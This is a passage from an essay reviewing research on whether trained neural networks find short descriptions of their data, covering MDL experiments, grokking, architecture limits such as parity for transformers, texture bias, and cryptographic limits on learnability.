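This comparison covers only a small part of the possible weight settings. Lan and colleagues examined a 51-by-51 grid of points on a random flat slice through the weights around each network. A flawed network with an even better MDL score could exist elsewhere, though they think it unlikely.

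### Adding the missing term

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six languages, including matched brackets, nested sums and a fragment of English about dogs chasing dogs. Each search started with a perfect network among the candidates, to test whether it would survive as an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks and kept those with better scores.

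Under MDL, the winning networks' loss on test strings was never more than 2% above the theoretical optimum. The worst cases were 16% above it with L1, 21% with L2 and 39% with no penalty beyond a cap on size. MDL also shrank inefficient hand-built networks, for example from 967 bits to 431 for the nested sums. But when it cut the network for the English fragment from 870 bits to 414, the smaller network gave zero probability to something grammatical, a mistake that isn't visible in the averages.

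These searches started from the solution, so they show which networks an objective prefers but give little evidence about how to find them. An earlier paper, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), provides some. The researchers trained small networks on an MDL score and obtained ones that recognise aⁿbⁿ and several harder languages, and others that add numbers. The networks were simple enough for the researchers to prove that many of them are correct for inputs of any length. This study also used evolutionary search, because weights were encoded as fractions, whose code length changes abruptly as the weight changes, leaving gradient descent no slope to follow.

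Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from perfect starting weights, without the MDL term. For the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with no other penalty either, the code for the weights grew from 599 bits to 20,043, but the test loss ended only 0.1% above the optimum. Small updates had turned round numbers into long fractions, and most of the extra bits probably describe digits that make no difference to the output. The increase would be much smaller under a code that rounded the weights sensibly. So part of the distance between trained networks and the shortest description comes from the code researchers use to measure it.

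### When the search fails

If the missing term is the problem, one remedy is an MDL objective that gradient descent can use. Peter Shaw and colleagues tried this for transformers, the design behind modern language models, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They first proved that suitable objectives exist. A transformer with fixed weights can interpret programs for a general-purpose computer, with extra input tokens holding the program. One can then choose a code that describes a transformer running a 500-bit program in 500 bits plus a constant. As the network gets larger, the minimum of such an objective comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve, whatever the dataset.

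The proof is about the shortest description, which training still has to find. Shaw and colleagues built a version of the objective that can be used with gradient descent, in which weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They also used a compiler, rather than training, to set a transformer's weights, so they knew a short solution existed.

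| Starting weights and objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56% |
| Random, MDL-style objective | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60% |
| Set by hand, MDL-style objective | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks labelled the training strings perfectly. The hand-set solution scored far better on the objective, but training from a random start ended with a description about 3,200 times as long. On longer strings, the randomly started networks did little better than guessing. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the shared values, which merged into a single broad cluster early on and so did not push the weights toward a few exact numbers.

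Parity is hard for gradient descent because flipping any one digit flips the answer, and a partly correct rule lowers the loss almost not at all. For most regularities in text, partial progress does lower the loss. Still, this experiment shows that adding the right term to the loss is not enough by itself to make networks find short programs.

### How short trained networks are

The evidence so far comes from tasks with a known, very short solution. For ordinary data nobody knows one, so we can only measure how much shorter a network's description is than the raw data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, showed that the description can be much shorter, even after accounting for the network's many weights.

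In one thought experiment, Bob already has the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and Alice wants to send him their labels. With ten equally likely classes, this takes about 166,000 bits without a model.

| Way of sending the labels | Total bits |
|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 |
| Network with 32 bits per weight | more than 428,000,000 |
| Network with weights pruned and rounded | more than 14,000,000 |
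| Variational code | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 |

In the prequential code, Bob repeats the training instead of receiving the weights, which cuts the message to 27% of the original. The resulting network gets 93% of unseen pictures right. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same method cuts the message from 199,000 bits to 4,100. Counting a network's millions of weights is therefore a poor way to measure how much it has learned.

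The same measurement can detect memorisation. A large network can fit randomly assigned labels, but no code can be expected to shorten them, by the same counting argument that applies to coin tosses. A low training loss alone wouldn't distinguish memorising labels from learning a pattern.

The variational code describes each weight only as precisely as the task needs, and training directly minimises the length of the whole message, including the weights. Yet the message was almost twice as long as the one from ordinary training, and the network classified fewer than 70% of new pictures correctly. As with parity, training for a short description produced a longer one than was available.

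A prequential message encodes labels, so attributing some of its bits to the network needs justification. Finzi and colleagues use a stricter method called requential coding, in which a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. Sending one of these examples to someone who already has the student takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, and adding up these bits over training gives the length of an actual code for the student. The prequential estimate is usually larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

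### Short for whom?

The extra bits a network needs while learning also predict how well it generalises. Lincen Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 for *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* and found that these bits had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The best-known alternative measure of how much the weights retain about the data had correlations of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors.

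Other experiments suggest that networks trade simplicity against accuracy at about the rate MDL predicts. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Tom Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable clue. In some versions, a small watermark gave a better clue than the digit's shape, but using it meant learning many separate patterns. As in the cancer example, MDL predicts that networks will switch to the longer rule once they have enough examples. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and MDL predicts a sudden switch.

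In both studies, however, "short" means short for that learner. Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule by how quickly a network learned it. The theorem of Yang and colleagues uses a code that gives short descriptions to the weights that the training procedure often produces. A pattern that is hard to learn by gradient descent, such as parity, is therefore long by either standard, even if a programmer could write it in one line. These results show that training finds descriptions that are short by the learner's own measure, which is a weaker claim than that their length comes near the Kolmogorov complexity Sutskever invoked.

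The watermark experiment also raises a difficulty for his third premise. With enough data, the networks largely stopped using the digit's shape and relied on the watermark instead, as an ideal compressor would have done. Getting closer to the shortest description therefore made them rely less on the feature that defined the label.

### Why simplicity comes free

Training finds short descriptions even though it has no term for L(H), partly because a simple function generally corresponds to more of the possible weight settings than a complex one. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all of them were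 equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. But some simple functions appeared repeatedly, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

Many settings of a network's weights produce the simplest function, which always answers "no", because the final bias only has to be negative enough, whatever the other weights are. A function with an irregular table of answers needs many weights to balance each other, so fewer settings produce it. Even a search that picked at random among the networks that fit the data would therefore tend to find a simple one.

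The room a function takes up can serve as a code. If a function occupies one part in 2ᵏ of the weight space, give it a codeword of k bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build a two-part code this way using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same predictions. They prove that, with n data points, the message exceeds the ideal length by about

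λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number that matters less. The coefficient measures how fast the region of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss.

Suppose a model has two weights. If both affect the loss, the settings whose loss is within ε of the best form a disc with an area proportional to ε. When ε is one in a million, specifying a point in the disc takes about 20 bits. If the second weight has no effect, the good settings form a long strip with a width proportional to √ε, and specifying a point takes about 10 bits. In a conventional statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. In neural networks, the good settings form many such strips and stranger shapes, so λ can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

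Urdshals and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). The estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values, but two very different methods gave consistent results for how the models' complexity changed.

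Both measures rose during training, so these language models were storing more and didn't become simpler overall. That doesn't rule out consolidation in particular places, since a model could replace a hundred special rules with one general rule while learning a million new facts. The theorem assumes independent data from a source that the network can match exactly. It shows that a short code exists, but not that training finds the best weights.

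### From a memorised table to a circle

Small networks sometimes make this kind of replacement. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that a network could memorise part of an arithmetic table, fail on the rest for thousands more training steps, and then rather suddenly get everything right. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network.

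Their network, a transformer with a single layer, learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network saw 30% of them. Storing those answers one by one takes 6.8 bits each, or about 26,000 bits in all. The method the network eventually used doesn't get longer as the number of examples grows:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, represented by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the numbers around a circle.
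2. It combines the two inputs with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine. The result is the angle of the sum. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k and adds up the results.

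The last step is necessary because on one circle a wrong answer can score nearly as well as the right one. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, k was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2.

The change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circular method while its test results stayed poor. Those results jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers, and without weight decay or a similar pressure the network didn't grok. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, Branton DeMoss and colleagues (2025) compressed networks at successive stages of training and found that their compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as they began to generalise.

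Weight decay helped here because the circular method needs smaller weights than the memorised table. The similar L2 penalty worked against the perfect counter for aⁿbⁿ, which needs large weights. A penalty on weight size is a good proxy for L(H) only when the general solution has small weights.

### How language models add

The "bag of heuristics" that Freeborn cites comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined four language models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, as they answered short arithmetic problems without writing out intermediate steps. A small share of the neurons did most of the computation. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit the pattern.

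For 47 + 38, some neurons might favour answers in the eighties and others answers ending in 5. Neither group computes the sum, but 85 is the only answer that both favour. In the model whose training history was traced, such rules were already the main source of correct answers early in training, so they weren't a late addition to a more principled method.

The contrast with grokking is real but can be overstated. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three models of similar size represent numbers on a helix and combine them much as the small network combines angles. A neuron that responds to the last digit could be one piece of such a system. But the small network was trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, with a constant penalty on large weights. Arithmetic is only a tiny part of a language model's training text,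 so a rule that halves the model's errors on sums barely changes its total loss.

### How much the gap matters

The size of the gap varies widely with the task. The trained network's MDL score was about 1.5 times the perfect network's for aⁿbⁿ, and thousands of times the perfect network's for parity. For ordinary images and text, the gap is unknown because nobody knows the shortest description. Prequential codes give an upper limit on its length, which is already far below the size of the raw labels.

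The flawed LSTM had still found a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, because it counted even on strings more than three times as long as any in its training data. Each arithmetic heuristic is also a real pattern. For example, a number ending in 7 plus one ending in 8 always ends in 5. The gap between what training finds and the shortest description matters much more under the stricter definition that McAllister attributes to Ladyman and Ross, which counts only the most compact pattern as real and would probably exclude almost everything in a trained network.

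However, extra length isn't a reliable sign of a bad rule. The network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ that had grown to 20,043 bits still worked almost perfectly, because the extra bits were mostly harmless digits. The parity networks failed as soon as the strings got longer, because their extra bits had taken the place of the rule. So the premise that training comes near the shortest description is too strong, but there is good evidence that it finds descriptions much shorter than the data. That is enough to show that networks learn real patterns in their data. It doesn't show that they have found the rule that produced the data, as Sutskever's argument requires when conditions change.

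## How architecture changes what a network can compress

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so how far data can be compressed depends on the machine that reads the description. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine makes little difference when the data are long enough. The choice of neural network architecture can make a large difference, because each architecture carries out some rules easily and others hardly at all.

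### The cost of changing machines

Suppose machines A and B run programs in different languages. A program for A will also run on B if it comes with an interpreter for A's language. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every string x,

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c.

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c doesn't depend on x, but it can be larger than the number of bits a pattern saves. In the table, a pattern halves the size of the data on machine A, and the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of code.

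| Length of the data (bits) | Shortest program on A | Upper limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 502,000 |

In the first row, the limit doesn't guarantee that the pattern saves any bits on B, since B can list the data in about 1,000 bits. In the last row, B must save almost as many bits as A.

A designer can also rig the result. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that copies an existing one, except that a very short program makes it print one chosen string. This can reverse which of two strings counts as simpler. Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that reasonable machines would differ so much. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, quote a remark of his from 1965 that their estimates should differ by hundreds of bits and not tens of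 thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be practically unique. (The novel has about three million characters. At two bits each, 500 bits is less than 0.01% of the total.)

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because it assumes that B can run any interpreter for as long as it needs. A standard network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it can't carry out a rule, it needs extra bits for every new item, so no constant bounds the difference. It might need ten million bits to encode ten million yes-or-no labels, while another architecture would only need enough bits to encode the rule once.

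### Information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the universal machine with a family V of predictors, such as all linear formulas or all networks of a certain design. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible outcome y. The family's uncertainty about Y, given X, is the shortest average code length that its members can reach:

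H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see x. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information is the number of bits per item that a family of predictors V can save by using x, not counting the bits that describe the predictor. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

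For example, let X be two fair coin tosses, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A family of models that includes this rule can predict Y exactly, so its V-information is one bit. A linear family, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, can do no better than predict 50% for every pair, so its V-information is zero. If we give it the product of the two tosses as a third input, its V-information rises to one bit, because Y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Computing the product makes the information usable to the linear family without adding any Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which helps a reader even though the encrypted text already determined the plain text.

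For linear predictors whose errors have a fixed spread, V-information is proportional to the share of variance they explain. Gurnee and Tegmark measured this share when they probed for latitude and longitude. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same idea to compare networks, since activations may contain a fact in a form that a given predictor can't use.

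V-information makes Dennett's criterion relative to a family of predictors, but the number of bits saved is still a fact for a given family and source of data. Experiments usually measure the bits saved by the predictor that training found, which may not be the best in the family. A network's failure to compress a pattern can therefore mean that its architecture can't express the rule or that training didn't find it.

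### Rules that need different kinds of memory

Computer scientists rank rules by the memory they require in the Chomsky hierarchy. Regular rules need a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. Many context-free rules need a stack, a pile from which one can take only the top item. Context-sensitive rules need a tape that the machine can move along and read at any point.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether this ranking predicts what networks learn. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. Some were basic recurrent networks (RNNs), a simpler design than the LSTM, and some of these also had a stack or a tape. The table shows each design's best accuracy, in percent. Guessing scores 20 on sorting and 50 on the other tasks.

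| Task | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (regular) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Repeat a string twice (context-sensitive) | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

The RNNs mostly followed the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues looked inside the stack network and found that it reversed strings by the textbook method, putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them off. LSTMs did well at sorting because they can count, and sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind.

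Transformers don't fit the ranking. They failed at parity, a regular task, but succeeded at sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because of the signals that mark each symbol's position. In the string-reversal task, strings of length 150 produced first-layer activations quite unlike any from training.

More data didn't help the failing designs, even when they had fitted the training strings perfectly. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that the same designs might have worked with other weights. The test also uses strings of lengths not seen in training, so a network that fails it may still have compressed the strings of the lengths it trained on.

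### Why parity is hard for a transformer

A transformer can express parity, as the hand-set network in Shaw's experiment showed. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why training rarely finds such a network for long strings. Their explanation uses average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s) and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

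A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. When it weights 100 bits equally, flipping one bit shifts the average by only about a hundredth, but that small shift has to reverse the output if the network is computing parity. Layer normalisation, a later step, can magnify the shift because it divides activations by their spread, which may be tiny. But this also makes the output sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.

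Hahn and Rofin prove that if a function's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even a very small random change to the weights will substantially alter the output, on average, for long enough inputs. The weight settings that compute such a function well therefore take up very little of the weight space.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with string length. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also trained networks on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random rule. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed a rule less sensitive than the original.

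The difficulty largely disappears if the transformer outputs the parity so far after each bit. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input bit, and Hahn and Rofin found little fragility even at lengths of around 300. Intermediate steps therefore let the same architecture use a pattern that it can hardly use in a single step.

The theorem covers very long inputs and transformers that see the whole string at once, and it describes the landscape that training has to search, not the search itself. Later work has kept the main finding. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers still struggle to learn parity on long inputs without written steps, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) develops a related explanation based on the curvature of the loss. (Some versions of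 parity are hard for every known efficient learner, for reasons that have nothing to do with transformers.)

### Texture and shape

Several patterns in a photograph may identify the same object, such as its shape and its texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which these two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

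Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. The original reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training data.

Architecture set a firmer limit in another of their tests, where a modified ResNet-50 that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels could barely use shapes. On ordinary photographs, the right answer was among its top five predictions 70% of the time, against 93% for the full network. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted pictures, which still contained the shapes, the patch network scored 10% and the full network 79%.

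Hermann and Chen (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that architecture had only small effects on the preference for texture. Cropping training images less aggressively and adding blur, noise and colour changes produced networks that classified images mostly by shape.

Some later models come close to people on the original test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% shape choices for a very large transformer, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 92% to 99% for image generators used as classifiers. The generators were smaller than that transformer and had trained on less data, so size can't be the whole explanation.

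Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the test's pictures spread the misleading texture over the background too, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Instead, they removed one kind of information at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

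| Observer | Texture smoothed | Local shape scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 62 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 64 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76 | 22 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Their comparison isn't quite even, because by their own measurements the smoothing meant to remove texture left about half of it, while the scrambling meant to remove shape left less than a fifth. Their comparison of training methods doesn't have this problem. Better training moved ResNet-50 most of the way to the human figure, almost level with a transformer of very different design. The training data also mattered. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images depended heavily on texture, and those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

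The question remained open in 2026. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also criticises the original pictures, but still finds, using an improved test, that the balance between shape and texture varies with architecture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still favoured texture on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and language guidance during training moved them towards shape.

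### Altered and reversed languages

Researchers can also rearrange text and test whether a network predicts it less accurately. If the rearrangement follows a fixed, reversible rule, an ideal compressor needs only a few extra bits to state the rule, so any large increase in the network's prediction error comes from the network.

Chomsky has argued that language models reveal little about human language because they learn languages that no person could acquire as easily as they learn real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions had the words in random order, and others had grammatical rules that involve counting words. The models learned real English more efficiently and did worse with the counting rules.

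*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that language models learn many impossible languages equally well, and that the hard ones are just more complex or random. Random shuffling is indeed a poor test of a network's biases. Ten different words can be arranged in 10! orders, so shuffling can add as many as 22 bits to a ten-word sentence, which no predictor could eliminate. The counting rules are better evidence because they add little or no randomness.

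Two studies extended the comparison to other languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that real languages as a group couldn't be distinguished from impossible ones by how well models learned them. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models learned each real language about as easily as its impossible variants, and often did better on the variants. On this evidence, GPT-2's design makes some rules harder to learn, but it doesn't reproduce the distinction linguists draw between human languages and impossible ones.

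Reading text backwards is a cleaner case because it adds no randomness. The probability of two words together is P(a)P(b|a), which equals P(b)P(a|b), and the probability of a whole book can likewise be calculated from either end. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) derives the general result that an ideal predictor needs the same number of bits in either direction.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found that sufficiently large models predict the next token slightly better than the previous one, and that this held across languages, model sizes and training times. They attribute the difference partly to calculations that are harder in one direction than the other. Suppose a text gives two random 1,000-bit primes and then their product. Reading forwards, a model that can multiply needs about 2,000 bits for the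 primes and almost none for the product. Reading backwards, a model that can't factor the product needs about 2,000 bits for it and nearly 1,000 more for one of the primes, after which it can find the other by division.

A network that compresses text slightly less well may still have learned as much useful knowledge. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained on reversed neuroscience papers predicted text less well than models trained on text in normal order, at all three sizes tested. But they scored about as well on BrainBench, where a model must pick which of two summaries gives a study's real results.

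### Which regularities survive

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that architectures have more in common than such differences suggest, because they are all biased towards simple functions and real data tend to be simple. Convolutional networks generalised well even on tables of data, such as advertising clicks and airline delays, that had been arranged as images in which neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. They also found that the probability GPT-3 models gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and that larger models were more strongly biased towards simple sequences. Even GPT-2 models with random weights were biased towards repetitive strings.

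Describing an architecture also takes few bits. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network whose code fits in 280 characters, or about 2,200 bits given a standard software library. If a compressor could choose its architecture for each dataset, describing that choice would add little to the compressed size of a large dataset. But a single trained network has a fixed architecture, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers can't carry out many short algorithms because they do limited computation per input. Their experiments show that different architectures can compress the same data, but they don't show that the architectures use the same features to do it.

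Networks with different architectures are most likely to learn the same regularity when many parts of the input each reveal a little about it. Country-level geography is a good example, since even Barenholtz's word vectors captured much of it. Preferences between two useful cues, such as texture and shape, are less stable, but they seem to depend more on data and training than on architecture. Larger models and better training have narrowed some of those differences.

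Networks are least likely to learn rules that need a growing memory or that depend on every part of a long input at once. This limits Sutskever's suggestion that a large enough network can replace any good compressor. For such rules, adding weights or data may help much less than adding a stack, a tape or room to write down intermediate steps.

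## Patterns that no efficient learner can extract

Some patterns are out of reach for any architecture. In Sutskever's example of two files, a good compressor works out the key to a substitution cipher. If the cipher were instead a modern one with a 256-bit key, the shortest program for both files would hardly grow, because it would only have to include the key and the cipher's instructions. But as far as anyone knows, no feasible compressor could find the key, and without it the encrypted file looks random. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it measures the length of the shortest program and not the time needed to find it.

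### A million bits from a seed

Computers usually calculate the random numbers they need. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. The generator in JAX, a software library for training neural networks, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator of this kind turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed, together with perhaps 8,000 bits of code for the generator, describes the whole output in less than 1% of its length. An observer with unlimited time could recover the seed. Each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so after 300 bits almost certainly only the right one is left. That seed determines the other 999,700 bits. But there are 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and checking them all at a billion billion a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

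Cryptographers call a generator G secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses. An efficient test D is a program that answers 0 or 1 in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For every such test, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

must be negligible, where s is a random seed and u is a truly random string as long as the output. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every c as the seed length k grows. The test may make use of the generator's code, so only the seed is secret. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this definition is equivalent to another, on which no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than half the time. A predictor that can't beat a coin has to pay a full bit for each bit of output, or about a million bits in all.

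Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if one-way functions exist, and Mazor and colleagues needed the same unproved assumption for their compressors that can't be turned into predictors.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit to the MDL sum. They consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any n-bit string, and draw samples, within T(n) steps. For data X, let P* be the program that minimises

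|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two terms at this minimum are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X))

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with T steps can put to use. Time-bounded entropy is the amount that still looks random to that observer. (V-information also depends on the predictor, but it leaves out the bits that describe it.)

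For n coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the entropy is about n and the epiplexity is a small constant. If the data are either 010101… or 101010…, with equal chances, both quantities are small. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts it better than a short one, and the bits this saves in encoding the data exceed the program's extra length.

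For a secure generator with a k-bit seed and an n-bit output, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H_poly(G(s)) ≤ n + c

S_poly(G(s)) ≤ c + nε,

where "poly" stands for any polynomial time limit, ε is the largest advantage of any efficient test, and c is a constant. The output therefore has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as coin tosses and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is only k bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k bits plus a constant.

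The proof turns a good model into a test. A model that saves at least t bits on an n-bit string gives that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to one, so the model can do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings, or one in 2ᵗ of all n-bit strings. On coin tosses, the model therefore saves t bits with a probability of at most 2^−t. Checking whether it saved t bits is an efficient test, so this can happen only slightly more often on the generator's output. Adding up these probabilities for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average saving of at most about one bit, plus nε. The bound on epiplexity follows because treating the data as coin tosses takes at most n + c bits in total, and the data term already takes up nearly all of that.

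The averages here are over all seeds. For any particular output, there is a short, fast program that contains the right seed, so the only difficulty is finding that program. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so applying it to a 256-bit seed requires assuming that the particular generator withstands every feasible attack.

### A simple rule under noise

Cryptographers design generators to hide their structure, but a simple rule can also be hard to find. Suppose every example is a random string of 1,000 bits with a yes-or-no label. The label is "yes" if a secret set of 20 positions holds an odd number of 1s. Each label then has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed. This problem is called noisy parity.

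Naming the 20 positions takes 138 bits, and knowing them saves 0.53 bits per label, so the savings match the length of the rule after about 260 labels. In principle, about that many labels are also enough to identify the set. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a general figure of roughly k log n examples for a set of k positions out of n.

Without the noise, each example gives a correct equation about which positions belong to the set. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, can usually find the set from a little over 1,000 of these equations, in about a billion simple steps. The noise makes this method fail, because the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Trying every possible set would mean checking about 3 × 10⁴¹ of them. Researchers believe that no algorithm can avoid a search of this kind, and that the number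 of steps must grow like n raised to a power proportional to k.

Gradient descent also gets no help from partly correct rules, since a guess with 19 of 20 positions right agrees with the labels only half the time. Theorists study this with statistical queries, in which a learner sees only averages over the data, each with a small error. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) notes that noisy versions of gradient descent learn this way. Such learners need on the order of nᵏ queries to find the set.

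That result doesn't apply directly to the gradient descent that engineers use. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the result lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas the errors in real training are random. Earlier work implies that gradient descent can learn any noiseless parity if the network is specially designed to carry out Gaussian elimination. So parity is hard for ordinary networks even without noise, and adding noise probably makes it hard for every efficient learner.

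Beliefs of this kind can change. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than experts had expected. However, a panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't come close to breaking the deployed standards.

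### Generators that transformers can predict

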